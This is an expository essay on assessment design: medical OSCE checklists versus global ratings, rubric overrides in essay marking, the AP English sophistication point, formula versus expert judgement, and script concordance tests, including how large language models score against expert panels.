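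Petrusa preferred to base scores on critical actions, perhaps with a bonus for candidates who complete all of them efficiently. His own example shows how hard it is to set a pass mark for such a list. At a station used by medical schools in North Carolina, students saw a man with a persistent cough, and clinicians named 11 actions as the minimum for acceptable care. Only 14% of 185 students did all 11. The pass rate was 49% if examiners allowed one omission, 80% if they allowed two, and 95% if they allowed three. About 94% of students listed tuberculosis among their three most likely diagnoses, yet two-thirds did not ask the man to cover his mouth when he coughed.

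Examiners could therefore produce almost any pass rate they wanted by forgiving more omissions. Petrusa's name for adjustments of this kind was "psychogymnastics".

### Setting the pass mark with global ratings

Borderline regression gives examiners a more principled way to choose the pass mark. Pell, Homer and Fuller (2015), in *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, describe its use at Leeds. At each station the examiner completes the checklist and separately gives a global grade. Statisticians then fit a straight line to the results of all the candidates at that station:

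Predicted checklist score = a + b × global grade

The pass mark is the score the line predicts for a candidate with a borderline grade. Suppose grades run from 0 (fail) through 1 (borderline) to 4 (excellent), and the line for a 20-mark station is 8 + 3 × grade. The pass mark is then 11. On a harder station, candidates with the same grades would get fewer marks, so the line and the pass mark would be lower.

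The global ratings are used only to set the pass mark, and candidates still pass or fail on their checklist scores. The method therefore cannot correct a checklist that ranks candidates in the wrong order. Suppose examiners at the headache station rate doctors like the one in the example as excellent and students like the one in the example as borderline. The line would then fall from 15 marks at borderline to 10 at excellent, so the pass mark would be 15 and every doctor rated excellent would fail.

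Schools can detect such a station because they have both the checklist score and the examiner's overall rating. In one Leeds station with 230 fourth-year students, all 61 whom examiners rated very good or excellent passed the checklist. Nine students whom examiners gave a clear pass failed the checklist, while 26 of the 48 rated borderline passed it. The disagreement was therefore around the pass mark, with no sign that the checklist put the strongest students at a disadvantage. Over four years, Pell and colleagues found a substantial mismatch of some kind in about 15–20% of stations.

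When nearly everyone gets full marks on a checklist, the scores hardly vary, so they may correlate weakly with examiners' ratings even if the checklist measures the right things. Khan and Khan calculated how much variation the two scores shared at each of 20 stations, and it ranged from 35% to 87%. The lowest figure came from a physical examination station where the average checklist score was 98%.

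### Replacing the checklist

Some examining bodies have stopped using checklists for certain tasks. Pell and colleagues mention that the main US licensing examination dropped its history-taking checklist because the checklist separated candidates poorly. In Canada, the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons certifies specialists, and some specialties have an applied examination, which may be an oral, a practical or an OSCE. Bhanji, Naik and colleagues (2024) report in *Competence by Design* that the College has moved the scoring of these examinations from checklists towards a global rating scale.

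Bhanji and colleagues' reasoning is close to the explanation for the Hodges result. A global scale lets examiners reward thoughtful answers over complete ones, and Bhanji and colleagues consider completeness more suitable for junior learners. The scale is also a practical response to Sadler's complaint that preset criteria leave out part of what makes work good. But the group includes leaders of the College's examinations and does not compare candidates' results under the two methods, so their account supports the rationale for the change more than its success.

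A global scale can also include scores above the level expected of the candidates. In *Feasibility and reliability of the pandemic-adapted online-onsite hybrid graduation OSCE in Japan*, examiners rate graduating medical students from 1 to 6, where 4 is the level expected at the start of postgraduate training and 6 is above the level expected at its end. Like Level 5 of the Milestones, a 6 is meant for performance well beyond the pass standard, but examiners can award it without a written list of what a candidate must do.

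### What global ratings cost

Global ratings require examiners to interpret what they see, so two examiners may disagree about the same performance. In the echocardiography study, agreement between raters was 0.95 for the checklist and 0.61 for the global rating, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A board can make up for this by averaging several examiners. If one examiner's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k examiners is approximately

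k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When r is 0.61, three examiners are needed to exceed a reliability of 0.80, a common target. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2014) found a reliability of 0.50 for a single global rating of residents on a Dutch emergency course, and calculated that four raters would be needed. With four raters per station, a ten-station circuit would require 40 doctors instead of ten.

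The checklists on that course were even less reliable, at 0.30 for whether residents made the correct decisions and 0.39 for whether they made them in time. The raters came from different specialties, and later discussions showed that they disagreed about which items were relevant. Raters therefore agree closely on a checklist only when its items need little interpretation.

Reliability depends on agreement between examiners, but also on a candidate's scores being reasonably consistent from one station to the next. Global ratings are often as consistent across stations as checklist scores, or more so. In a study of surgical skills, Regehr and colleagues found that experts' global ratings were more consistent across stations than checklist scores, and that having a checklist as well did not improve the ratings. Cunnington, Neville and Norman divided 96 medical students between checklist scoring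 and a single global rating per station, and found the two methods equally reliable.

Consistent ratings may still measure the wrong thing. *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies* (Smee, 2007) analysed the results of 1,587 candidates at two stations in a medical licensing examination. In the first of its two studies, the rating scales had higher internal consistency (0.87 and 0.79) than the checklists (0.55 and 0.64). But the ratings correlated most strongly with separate ratings of how the candidate interacted with the patient, so examiners may have given high marks for clinical skill to candidates who were just pleasant to watch.

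A global rating also has a ceiling, but it is set by the examiner's knowledge rather than by the criteria. At the headache station, the examiner has to understand why the doctor asked about the patient's jaw. An examiner who did not know the signs of giant cell arteritis might think the interview hurried and incomplete, and the doctor would then score low on both the global rating and the checklist.

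## Essays better than their criteria: when markers override the rubric

Medical examiners who distrust a checklist can replace it with a global rating. Teachers grading an essay can instead score it on the criteria and then change the result if it misrepresents the essay as a whole. This holistic override lets markers reward a quality that nobody thought to list, but it also allows inconsistent or unfair marking.

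### Sadler's case against fixed lists

Sadler (2009) makes the fullest argument that criteria miss some of what makes work good, in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*. He limits it to tasks with no single correct answer, such as essays, designs and client interviews, where two very different pieces of work can be equally good. He excludes tasks whose criteria cover everything that quality could mean, such as devising a method for solving a class of problems, where a teacher can test whether the method works, how efficient it is and how it handles difficult cases.

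Sadler observes that markers usually form a view of the whole essay while noticing particular strengths and faults, and decide on the level for each criterion afterwards. Experienced markers sometimes find that their overall judgement conflicts with their ratings on the criteria. An essay they consider brilliant may not be outstanding on every criterion, as the highest total requires. Another may do well on every criterion and still strike them as mediocre.

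Sometimes the marker can't explain why an essay seems better than its rubric score. When she can, it is because the essay has a decisive quality that the rubric doesn't list, which Sadler calls an emergent criterion. He considers only cases where the marker has checked that this quality is not a listed criterion under another name or a combination of several.

He does not blame careless teachers for these omissions. Published lists for written work commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, but he had collected more than 50 from such lists and thought he could have found more. Even a list of 12 leaves out over three-quarters of the criteria he knew. Teachers also choose different criteria for the same kind of essay, so an essay's grade may depend on whose list the marker uses.

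A longer list of criteria would help less than one might expect. Criteria that look separate on paper often overlap in use, so the first few may already cover nearly everything a marker noticed. Some qualities are hard to put into words, and Sadler thinks people can learn to recognise some of them only through experience. Criteria also interact. A loose structure may ruin a technical report but suit a reflective essay with a strong personal voice. Six criteria form 15 pairs and 42 larger combinations, and adding up separate scores accounts for none of them.

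Sadler proposes a test of whether a list of criteria is sufficient. The list is incomplete if anyone can find or create even one convincing example of either an undoubtedly outstanding work that does not excel on all the criteria, or a work that is clearly strong on all the criteria but not of high quality.

The test depends on judges who can recognise outstanding work without the list of criteria, so it will not persuade anyone who distrusts their judgement. A list could also pass the test and still have a ceiling. If two essays excel on every criterion but one is much better than the other, neither counts against the list.

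### Two essays with 85 marks

Suppose history students have to explain why a town's population fell in the 1840s, and the rubric gives up to 20 marks for each of five criteria. One student writes a sound account of emigration and failed harvests. Another notices that the clerks who compiled the figures had switched from counting people to counting households, and shows that the population probably never fell. This second essay is hard to follow in places, and some of its references are incomplete.

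| Criterion | Brilliant essay | Competent essay |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | 20 | 17 |
| Evidence | 18 | 17 |
| Structure | 13 | 17 |
| Style | 19 | 17 |
| Referencing | 15 | 17 |
| Total | 85 | 85 |

A brilliant essay that shows the question rests on a mistake gets no extra marks for doing so, because it already has full marks for argument and no other criterion rewards the discovery. The rubric also adds up the scores, so a competent essay can make up for a weaker argument with marks for structure and referencing.

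Changing the weights does little. If argument counted double, the brilliant essay would score 87.5% (105 marks out of 120) and the competent one 85% (102 marks). Combining the scores differently could do more, though not always in the right direction. If the top band required at least 15 marks on every criterion, only the competent essay would qualify. If it required 20 for argument, only the brilliant one would. Sadler suspects that markers use rules like these without realising it, perhaps different ones at different grades, and that this explains some of their disagreements with the totals.

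Suppose the marker thinks the brilliant essay deserves 95, but its criterion scores add up to 85. She can accept the 85 because she regards the rubric as authoritative. She can raise the criterion scores until they add up to 95, for instance by giving 20 for evidence and 18 each for structure and referencing. Or she can override the total openly by recording the 85, awarding 95 and explaining why.

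Sadler says that markers commonly respond by changing the criterion scores. He also quotes a 1963 book on research in written composition, which describes beginners who decide the total from a general impression and then divide it among the criteria.

This is the worst of the three options because it hides the override. The student reads that her structure was nearly excellent, so she has little reason to improve it, and she never learns how much the marker valued her discovery. If the department later reviews its scores, it will find no sign that the rubric failed. Sadler reports that teachers are reluctant to mention the practice to students or colleagues, partly because it could look like "fudging".

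An open override can also be unfair to students. Sadler argues that a teacher who publishes a fixed list of criteria makes an implicit contract with students to use only those, and the list almost never allows exceptions. A student who spent her last evening correcting references because the rubric gave 20 marks for them could fairly complain if someone else gained ten marks for a quality the rubric did not mention.

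### What the evidence on markers supports

Sadler developed his observations through conversations with academics. He does not report how many he spoke to or how many recognised each problem, and some recognised a problem only after he had described it in detail. These conversations are reasonable evidence that such conflicts happen in a range of disciplines, and a few convincing cases are enough for his sufficiency test. But the conversations can't show how often rubrics undervalue brilliant work, or whether the marker's impression was more accurate than the rubric total.

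For *Mark my words*, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) asked 12 lecturers at two universities to think aloud while grading two written assignments. The lecturers judged the work as a whole, and many did not use the written criteria at all. Those who did mostly turned to them afterwards, to refine, check or justify a grade. The sample is small, but the result supports Sadler's description and suggests that some scores that look analytic are holistic judgements.

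Holistic judgements may still reward the wrong things. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019) examined 3,436 essay answers from second- and third-year examinations in a British university department. Markers gave each answer an overall mark, as usual, and also rated it on seven criteria. A team of three lecturers had set down how much they expected each criterion to count. The researchers then used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate how much each criterion contributed to predicting the overall marks.

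| Group of criteria | Expected, year 2 | Estimated, year 2 | Expected, year 3 | Estimated, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking | 50% | 32% | 60% | 31% |
| Knowledge and understanding | 45% | 51% | 35% | 52% |
| Writing skills | 5% | 17% | 5% | 17% |

The lecturers expected critical thinking to count the most, and to count more in the third year than in the second. In the estimates, it counted less than knowledge in both years, and its weight did not increase. The relevance and range of the literature the student discussed was the best single predictor of the mark.

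Markers did not consciously apply these percentages as weights. Several criteria were strongly correlated, so their effects are hard to separate, and the three lecturers may not have represented the whole department. The study also did not analyze exceptional essays separately. Still, a marker who believes she is rewarding original thought may be responding largely to how much the student has read. The department later replaced its holistic marks with a formula.

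### A point for sophistication

An examining body can reserve a few marks for quality that the other criteria miss, instead of leaving markers to override the rubric. The College Board does this in Advanced Placement (AP) English, a college-level course for American high school students. In 2025, 3,121 readers scored the AP English Language examinations of 617,689 students (Neal, 2025, *Chief Reader Report on Student Responses*). Each student writes three essays.

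Readers used to score each AP English Language essay holistically from 0 to 9. According to a school's copy of the *AP English Language and Composition 9-point Rubric*, a 9 met the description of an 8 and was also "especially full or apt" in its analysis or showed particularly impressive control of language. As with the 2021 description of GCSE grade 9, readers had to decide how much better than an 8 an essay had to be to earn a 9.

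The *AP English Language and Composition Scoring Rubrics* (2019) introduced a six-point analytic scheme that autumn. A reader can award one point for the thesis, up to four for evidence and commentary, and one for sophistication. College Board's *2025 AP English Language and Composition Scoring Guidelines Set 2* (2025) describes the last of these as a point for "sophistication of thought and/or a complex understanding of the rhetorical situation". On the synthesis essay, in which students build an argument from several supplied sources, they can earn it in any of four ways:

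- exploring complexities or tensions across the sources;
- setting out the implications or limitations of an argument in a broader context;
- making rhetorical choices that consistently strengthen the argument;
- writing in a consistently vivid and persuasive style.

The quality must be part of the student's argument, "not merely a phrase or reference". Openings such as "Since the beginning of time" do not earn the point, nor does a passing remark that some people disagree.

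The sophistication point works like a small override written into the rubric. Students know about it in advance, which answers the complaint about the implicit contract. But it can add only one point, and the College Board has listed the ways to earn it. An essay with the thesis point, three evidence points and the sophistication point gets 5. So does a less sophisticated essay with the thesis point and all four evidence points. They tie, as the two history essays with 85 marks did.

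College Board's *AP English Language and Composition* (2021) reports that 14% of students earned the sophistication point on the synthesis essay in that year's main paper examination, while 12% and 6% earned it on the other two essays. On the synthesis essay, about 26% of students earned all four evidence points and nearly all earned the thesis point, so about a quarter would have shared the maximum score if there were no sophistication point. The sophistication point reduced that share to 8%.

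Since 14% earned the point and only 8% had a perfect score, about two in five of those who earned it lost a point elsewhere. This fits Sadler's claim that work can be exceptional in one way without excelling on every criterion. But the evidence is weaker than his test requires, because an essay can be sophisticated without being outstanding as a whole.

It is less clear how consistently readers award the sophistication point. The 2021 results include no figure for agreement between readers. Neal's 2025 report gives average essay scores of 3.78, 3.51 and 3.56 out of 6, but it doesn't give the rate at which readers awarded the point or a measure of their agreement on it. A percentage of agreement would be easy to misread because the point is rare. Two readers who each gave it to a random 6% of essays would agree on about 89% of them, nearly always because both had withheld it.

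Rarity also makes mistaken awards matter more. Suppose 10% of essays deserve the point, and a reader gives it to 80% of those and to 5% of the rest. She awards it to 12.5% of all essays, and more than a third of her awards are mistakes. The damage is limited because the point is only one of six. According to *Helping Students Earn the Sophistication Point in AP English*, a guide from the educational publisher Perfection Learning, many students get the highest overall AP grade without earning the point on any essay.

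An opinion piece in Inside Higher Ed urged scorers to consider ignoring the point because the writer saw it as inequitable and socially constructed. The complaint has some force when students earn the point for a "vivid and persuasive" style, since readers may prefer the prose that privileged schools teach. It is weaker when they earn it by identifying a real limitation in their own argument.

### Teaching students to be sophisticated

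Once an examining body names an emergent quality and awards a mark for it, teachers can prepare students for it. Some of this teaching makes students better writers, so they deserve the higher score. Neal reports that students most often earned the point on the 2025 argument essay by consistently identifying complexities in the claim they had to discuss. He advises teachers to give students practice in going beyond a simple yes or no and in qualifying their claims.

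Other kinds of preparation may also weaken the link between the point and good writing. Will Jurkiewicz teaches AP English Literature, a related course with the same kind of point, and scores its examinations. In *AP Reader Reflection*, Jurkiewicz (2026) reports that most of his students earn the point on untimed work, but only 10% earn it on the examination's second question, which asks them to analyse an unfamiliar passage. He had taught them to read texts from several critical perspectives, and concluded that this took more time than they had. He now plans to have them focus on the characters' psychology, because he wants a strategy that is "natural, easy, and fast".

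This may be good advice, as the best essays he read analysed a mother and daughter with insight. But if every student learned to add a paragraph about the characters' psychology, readers would have to distinguish insight from a practised routine. The gap between his students' untimed and timed results also suggests the point partly measures speed and familiarity with the text.

The College Board's list of openings that do not earn credit would help readers avoid rewarding the crudest routines. Researchers could test whether the list is enough by having experienced teachers judge each year's scored essays without the rubric, then checking whether essays with the point remained as clearly better than those without it. If the difference shrank while more students earned the point, teaching to it would be a likely cause.

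### Formulas against expert judgement

Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgement for decades, and their results are a serious problem for anyone who wants to let markers override a total. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared two ways of making a prediction from information about a person. An expert can weigh the information in her head, or a formula can combine it the same way every time.

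Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas substantially outperformed experts in 33–47% of the studies and did substantially worse in 6–16%.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compares formulas with expert judgement in hiring and admissions. Predictions of job performance had a correlation of 0.44 with later performance when a formula combined the information about applicants, and 0.28 when experts did. If both predictions and performance follow a bell curve, the formula would correctly pick the better of two random employees about 65% of the time and the experts about 59%. The experts did worse even when they knew the job and the organisation well.

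A likely reason is that a formula applies the same weights to every applicant, while essay markers get tired and change theirs. Sadler acknowledges that studies since the 1920s have found serious faults in holistic marking. A run of excellent essays can lower the grade of an average one that follows, and markers may become more lenient or severe as they work through a pile. Some are influenced by a student's race or gender, or by what they know of the student's personality. Markers also hold different standards, which they may defend as an academic right.

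Scoring by criteria does not remove these problems, because a marker still has to judge each criterion. Sadler points out that markers often agree on an essay's total while differing substantially on its parts. Adding up the criterion scores makes this more likely, because differences can cancel out. One marker could give the brilliant history essay 20 for argument and 13 for structure while another gave it 13 and 20, and both would reach 85. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* reviews studies that disagree about which method produces more consistent marks.

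Sadler doubts that the research on formulas applies to grading. He reads its results as mixed, with experts consistently outperforming formulas in some settings, and he identifies three differences between selection and grading. Selection formulas often use real measurements, while a score of 17 for structure is itself a judgement. Researchers fit the weights in a selection formula to data, while teachers choose theirs. Most importantly, an employer can eventually check a prediction against how well the person does the job, but no later event reveals an essay's true grade.

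The point about weights is the weakest, because Sadler himself reports that in some studies equal or even random weights worked nearly as well as fitted ones. The lack of an independent check is a better reply, but it counts against overrides as well as rubrics, because nobody can show that the rubric's total is right or that the override improved it. A formula then has the advantage of consistency, since two students with the same scores at least get the same grade.

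A better reason not to apply the research to every override is that the comparisons mostly concern how to combine information the formula can use, whereas an emergent criterion is information the rubric does not contain. Meehl allowed for such cases. A formula may predict very well when a man goes to the cinema, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should disregard the prediction. The danger is that experts find too many of these exceptions. The student's discovery about the population figures is a plausible one because it is rare, important and missing from the rubric. A feeling that her essay has a special elegance is much less convincing.

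### When an override is defensible

Even if a rubric omits nothing, some essays will seem much better than their totals because of ordinary marking error. Suppose the standard error is 4 marks for the total and 6 for a marker's overall impression, and the errors are independent. The impression will then be at least 10 marks above the total for about 8 essays in 100. The best estimate for an essay with a total of 85 and an impression of 95 would be about 88, so a marker who raised the total to 95 would usually be overcorrecting.

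To justify overriding the rubric, a marker should be able to identify a quality that the rubric leaves out, that matters for the purpose of the assignment, and that another reader can find in the essay. A strong impression is not enough. If she only thinks that structure should count for less in this case, she is reweighting criteria the rubric already includes, and experts tend to do worse than a formula at that kind of decision.

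Raising a mark is also easier to defend than lowering one. A student who meets every published criterion has done what the teacher asked, even if the result is dull. The hardest case for this view is Sadler's example of a polished essay that barely addresses the question, where marks for presentation would reward the wrong thing. A teacher can prevent this by publishing a rule that an essay must answer the question to pass. But where a fixed share of students gets the top grade, as in the first GCSE 9s, raising one student's mark can lower another student's grade.

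Written reasons help answer the objection that an override is arbitrary or hides a bias. The student, a colleague or an appeal panel can check a claim such as "shows that the clerks changed what they counted", but not "an outstanding piece of work". If Sadler is right that some qualities are hard to describe, markers who must give written reasons will be unable to reward those qualities unless they can point to particular passages or compare the essay with another one. A written reason also does not prove that the judgement was sound, because a marker can invent a respectable one after deciding on the grade, as the lecturers who used criteria for justification may have done.

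A second marker protects better against error and personal taste, provided she doesn't know the first marker's opinion. In the example, averaging two independent impressions would cut the number of essays that seem at least 10 marks too low from about 8 in 100 to about 4. Averaging would not help if both markers had the same prejudice or missed the same strength. Reading every essay twice takes a lot of time, but a department could use second markers just for proposed overrides and a random sample of other essays. Without the sample, only students whose first marker noticed something unusual could get a higher mark.

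Markers can also compare their standards before they grade. The London School of Economics' guidance, *Marking and moderation*, recommends calibration so that markers understand and apply the standards consistently. Sadler's later work makes calibration central to holistic assessment, according to *Applying Sadler's principles in holistic assessment design* (2023), which describes an English course for international science students at a Canadian university. The instructor tried to write a rubric but could not find one that rewarded sophisticated interpretations without penalising acceptable descriptions too heavily, and instead assessed 65 students through short individual conversations about their science textbooks.

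The course also addresses the complaint that students cannot prepare for criteria that emerge during marking. Students practised analysing and discussing texts throughout the term so that they would know what good work looked like before the assessment. The account is a reflection by the task's designers and does not compare the grades with those from another method, so it shows that the approach is feasible but not that it is more accurate. A teacher who marks essays with a rubric can add a published exception. For example, markers could award up to ten extra marks for an important quality not listed in the rubric, provided they give written reasons and a second reader agrees.

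Overrides can also be unfair because two students may show the same unlisted quality, but only one may have a marker willing to reward it. If several markers give similar reasons for their overrides, the department can address this by adding a criterion for next year, such as testing the assumptions behind the question. It should apply the new criterion to this year's essays only if it re-marks all of them.

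The revised list will still be a selection from a larger pool, and students will adapt to it. Some may dispute the premise of every question, even when the premise is sound, because they expect marks for it. The department would then need to require, as the College Board does, that the challenge be part of the argument and supported by evidence.

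## Script concordance tests: scoring doctors against a panel

The script concordance test assesses medical reasoning. A panel of experienced doctors takes the test, and candidates earn marks by giving the answers that panel members gave. Using a panel makes the score less dependent on one person's judgment, much as a second reader does for an essay's grade.

Medical educators designed the script concordance test for uncertain situations, where competent doctors may disagree. *Script concordance testing* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a 58-year-old woman who has had attacks of vertigo for two weeks but feels well between them. Candidates imagine they are considering Ménière's syndrome, a disorder of the inner ear, then learn that the patient recently had a skin lesion removed. They rate how this affects the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (far less likely)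 to +2 (far more likely), with 0 for no effect.

Many doctors would presumably answer 0, because a skin lesion seems unrelated to the ear. Others might answer −1, because the lesion could have been a melanoma, which can spread to the brain and cause vertigo. That would make Ménière's syndrome a little less likely.

The test's name comes from a theory that doctors organise their knowledge in "scripts", which link an illness to its usual features and treatment. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, recommend a one-hour test of about 20 cases with three questions each. They warn that candidates shouldn't use 0 to mean "no opinion", since it takes experience to say that a finding doesn't matter.

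### How the panel sets the marks

The credit for an answer is the number of panel members who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. Suppose ten panel members answer the question about the skin lesion.

| Answer | Panel members | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.17 |
| +1 | 0 | 0 |
| +2 | 0 | 0 |

The panel members would average 0.77 on this question, so a candidate can score higher than the typical expert. But a candidate can reach 100% on the whole test only by giving the panel's most popular answer to every question.

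Suppose instead that all ten had answered 0. A candidate who answered −1 because she thought of melanoma would get no marks, even if research on thousands of similar patients later proved her right, while a colleague who answered 0 without ever thinking of melanoma would get full marks. In an oral examination she might have persuaded the examiner, but here the panel's answers are already fixed and she has no chance to explain hers. If she were right against the whole panel on 6 questions out of 60 and chose its favourite answer on the rest, she would score 90%, while a candidate who chose the panel's favourite answer every time would score 100%.

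The best argument for accepting this is that someone who disagrees with a whole panel is usually wrong. If 15 doctors each have a 60% chance of choosing the better of two answers, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 79% of the time. But if most doctors share a misconception and each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right 21% of the time. Shared misconceptions do occur. In a study that compared doctors with an AI model, all the groups overestimated how likely uncommon conditions were, according to allenlimd's commentary, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*.

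The test also leaves out part of what makes a doctor good. Lubarsky and colleagues point out that it doesn't assess whether candidates can think of a hypothesis or collect the right information, because the question supplies both. The doctor at the headache station who thought to ask about the patient's jaw would get no credit for that on this test.

### Who sits on the panel

According to research cited by Fournier and colleagues, high-stakes tests need about 15 panel members for acceptable reliability, having more than 20 adds little, and having fewer than 10 increases error. If one member of the panel of ten switched from 0 to −1, the credit for −1 would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. In a panel of 20 with the same proportions, one switch would raise it only to 0.64.

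They recommend doctors with broad experience in the field over experts in a narrow part of it, because the aim is to compare candidates with the profession they want to join. This makes sense for trainees, but it could penalize a candidate who knows more about a rare disease than anyone on the panel. The right panel also depends on the test's purpose. To test family doctors on gynaecology, an examiner could recruit gynaecologists or family doctors who see many gynaecology patients, and the same answer might earn different marks depending on the panel.

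### Whether scores rise with experience

The main evidence for the test is that more experienced people score higher. Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009), in *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, tested 70 medical students, 38 residents and 47 specialists. Students averaged 51.6, residents 71.2 and specialists 76.7. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student would outscore a resident about 6% of the time, and a resident would outscore a specialist about 31% of the time. The test therefore separated students from residents much better than it separated residents from specialists.

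*Construct validity of script concordance testing* reports a smaller difference in general medicine, where 13 general practitioners averaged 70.4 and 105 students averaged 64.9. Fourth-year students scored about five points higher than third-year students.

These results rule out the kind of reversal that Hodges and colleagues found with checklists, at least on these tests. They don't establish that higher scorers reason better. With experience, doctors learn what findings mean, but they also pick up their profession's habits, including any bad ones, and either could bring their answers closer to the panel's.

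Asking candidates for their reasons can help tell sound reasoning from lucky guesses. Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, had medical students write down why they chose each answer. But the researchers judged these explanations against the panel's, so a student with a correct argument that no panel member had considered could still count as a faulty reasoner.

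### The advantage of cautious answers

Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, argued for abandoning the usual scoring rule. One objection is that it produces logically inconsistent answer keys. If four panel members choose −1, two choose 0 and four choose +1, a candidate gets full marks for saying either that the finding makes the diagnosis less likely or that it makes the diagnosis more likely, but only half marks for the middle answer, 0.

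They also objected to how researchers had measured reliability. Most relied on coefficient alpha, which describes how consistently candidates perform across the questions under one answer key. A high alpha does not show that candidates would get similar scores with a different panel or on a retake.

Their most damaging finding was that candidates could greatly raise their scores by never choosing −2 or +2. A candidate who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of those who used the scale as intended.

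| Answer | Panel, question 1 | Panel, question 2 | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect (0) | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Weak effect (+1 on question 1, −1 on question 2) | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Strong effect (+2 on question 1, −2 on question 2) | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |

A candidate who recognises the direction of both effects but overstates them scores 40%, while one who answers 0 to both questions without reading them scores 60%.

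Defenders can reply that the reanalysis used one test with a panel of only eight. On three other tests, each with at least 15 panel members, someone who answered 0 throughout would have scored between 0.7 and 2.2 standard deviations below the average candidate. That is a much less impressive score, though on one of these tests it would still have matched medical students who took the test seriously. Real candidates chose 0 for only 21–31% of their answers, so few if any seem to have used the trick.

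Test writers can also make answering 0 to every question less effective. On one of the three tests, reducing the share of questions where the panel favoured 0 to less than 10% pushed the all-0 score to more than two standard deviations below the average. But those questions test whether a doctor can recognise an irrelevant finding, and testing that skill is one of the format's main attractions.

Lubarsky and colleagues defend the inconsistent answer keys on the grounds that partial credit fairly reflects practice, since experienced doctors often interpret the same finding differently. This is convincing when the panel splits between −1 and −2, but less so when it splits between −1 and +1, because a finding cannot make the same diagnosis both more and less likely. An examiner could drop such questions or give credit only for the most popular answer. *The psychometric properties of five scoring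 methods applied to the script concordance test* (2005) compared partial-credit and single-answer methods on a kidney medicine test and found few differences in their performance. Under both kinds of scoring, the panel still decides which answer is best. In a 2014 letter, Lineberry and colleagues maintained that strong inferences about examinees require stronger evidence.

### Language models against the panel

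In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, McCoy and colleagues gave ten large language models 750 script concordance questions. The questions came from ten sets that 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified doctors) had also answered. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarizes the results.

OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%, o1-preview at 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 at 55.5% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview at 52.1%. The models matched or beat students on several of the examinations but scored below senior residents and attending physicians. They usually do much better on multiple-choice medical examinations.

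The models, especially those trained to reason step by step before answering, chose the ends of the scale too often. McCoy, a neurology resident, told The Gateway (*Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*) that about 30% of the questions contained irrelevant findings, and that the models treated these as significant about 90% of the time. PcMED Project suggests that training models to explain their thinking may make them less flexible under uncertainty. That could be part of the explanation, but o3, which was also trained to reason, scored highest.

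The critique of the scoring rule also applies to the models, because one that gets the direction right but overstates the effect loses marks in the same way as the candidate with 40%. Researchers could check how much this lowered the scores by changing every −2 to −1 and every +2 to +1, then scoring the models again. It would also help to report the score for answering 0 to every question. If that strategy earned full credit on the 30% of questions with irrelevant findings and averaged 0.3 on the rest, it would score 51%, almost as much as Gemini. Overstatement cannot explain all the lost marks, though, because a model that recognised an irrelevant finding would have answered 0.

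Later results, from other kinds of test, are mixed. Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, reports a study by Brodeur and colleagues in which o1-preview diagnosed 76 emergency patients more accurately than attending physicians, according to graders who did not know whose answers they were reading. o1-preview was one of the models that fell short of attending physicians on the script concordance questions. allenlimd gives its accuracy at triage as 67%, against 50–55% for two physicians, and notes that the gap was no longer statistically significant at admission, when more information was available.

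The two results are compatible, because a model can overreact to single findings and still name the right disease. In 2026 Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, reported scores on its own measure of clinical competence ranging from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for Grok 4 and GPT-5. Newer models generally scored higher. The models in McCoy's study date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would do.

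Some educators are also considering using language models as the panel. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners Using AI-Generated Script Concordance Tests* (2025) explores using simulated experts instead of human ones, who take time to recruit. But simulated experts based on one model would probably share its errors. If that model gave too much weight to irrelevant findings, candidates would earn marks for doing the same.

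### Worse reasoning or different reasoning

A model may score low because it weighs findings badly, or because it weighs them correctly where the panel does not. The score cannot distinguish between the two because the answer key contains only the panel's opinions. With irrelevant findings, bad weighing is the more plausible explanation, since the models are unlikely to have discovered medical significance in nearly all of them. That conclusion relies on medical judgement, because the score would be the same if they had.

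To find out whether the panel or the model is right, researchers need to know what happened to patients. They could collect records of several hundred people with the same symptoms and the same new finding, then get an estimate of the probability of a particular disease from both the panel and the model. Suppose the panel's estimate is 30% and the model's is 60%. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast error, is the average squared difference between the forecast and each patient's outcome (1 if the patient had the disease, 0 if not), so a lower score is better.

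| Patients who had the disease | Panel's error | Model's error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 45% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.24 |

The model could lose the same marks on a script concordance test in all three rows. Its reasoning is worse than the panel's in the first row and better in the last. In the middle row, the model and the panel disagree but are equally accurate.

With 200 patients, the standard error of the observed share would be about 3 percentage points, so the study could distinguish 30% from 60% but not from 33%. Every patient's record would also need a reliable final diagnosis. Doctors tend to order the decisive test only for patients they suspect of having the disease, so a study limited to those patients could make the finding look more or less important than it is.

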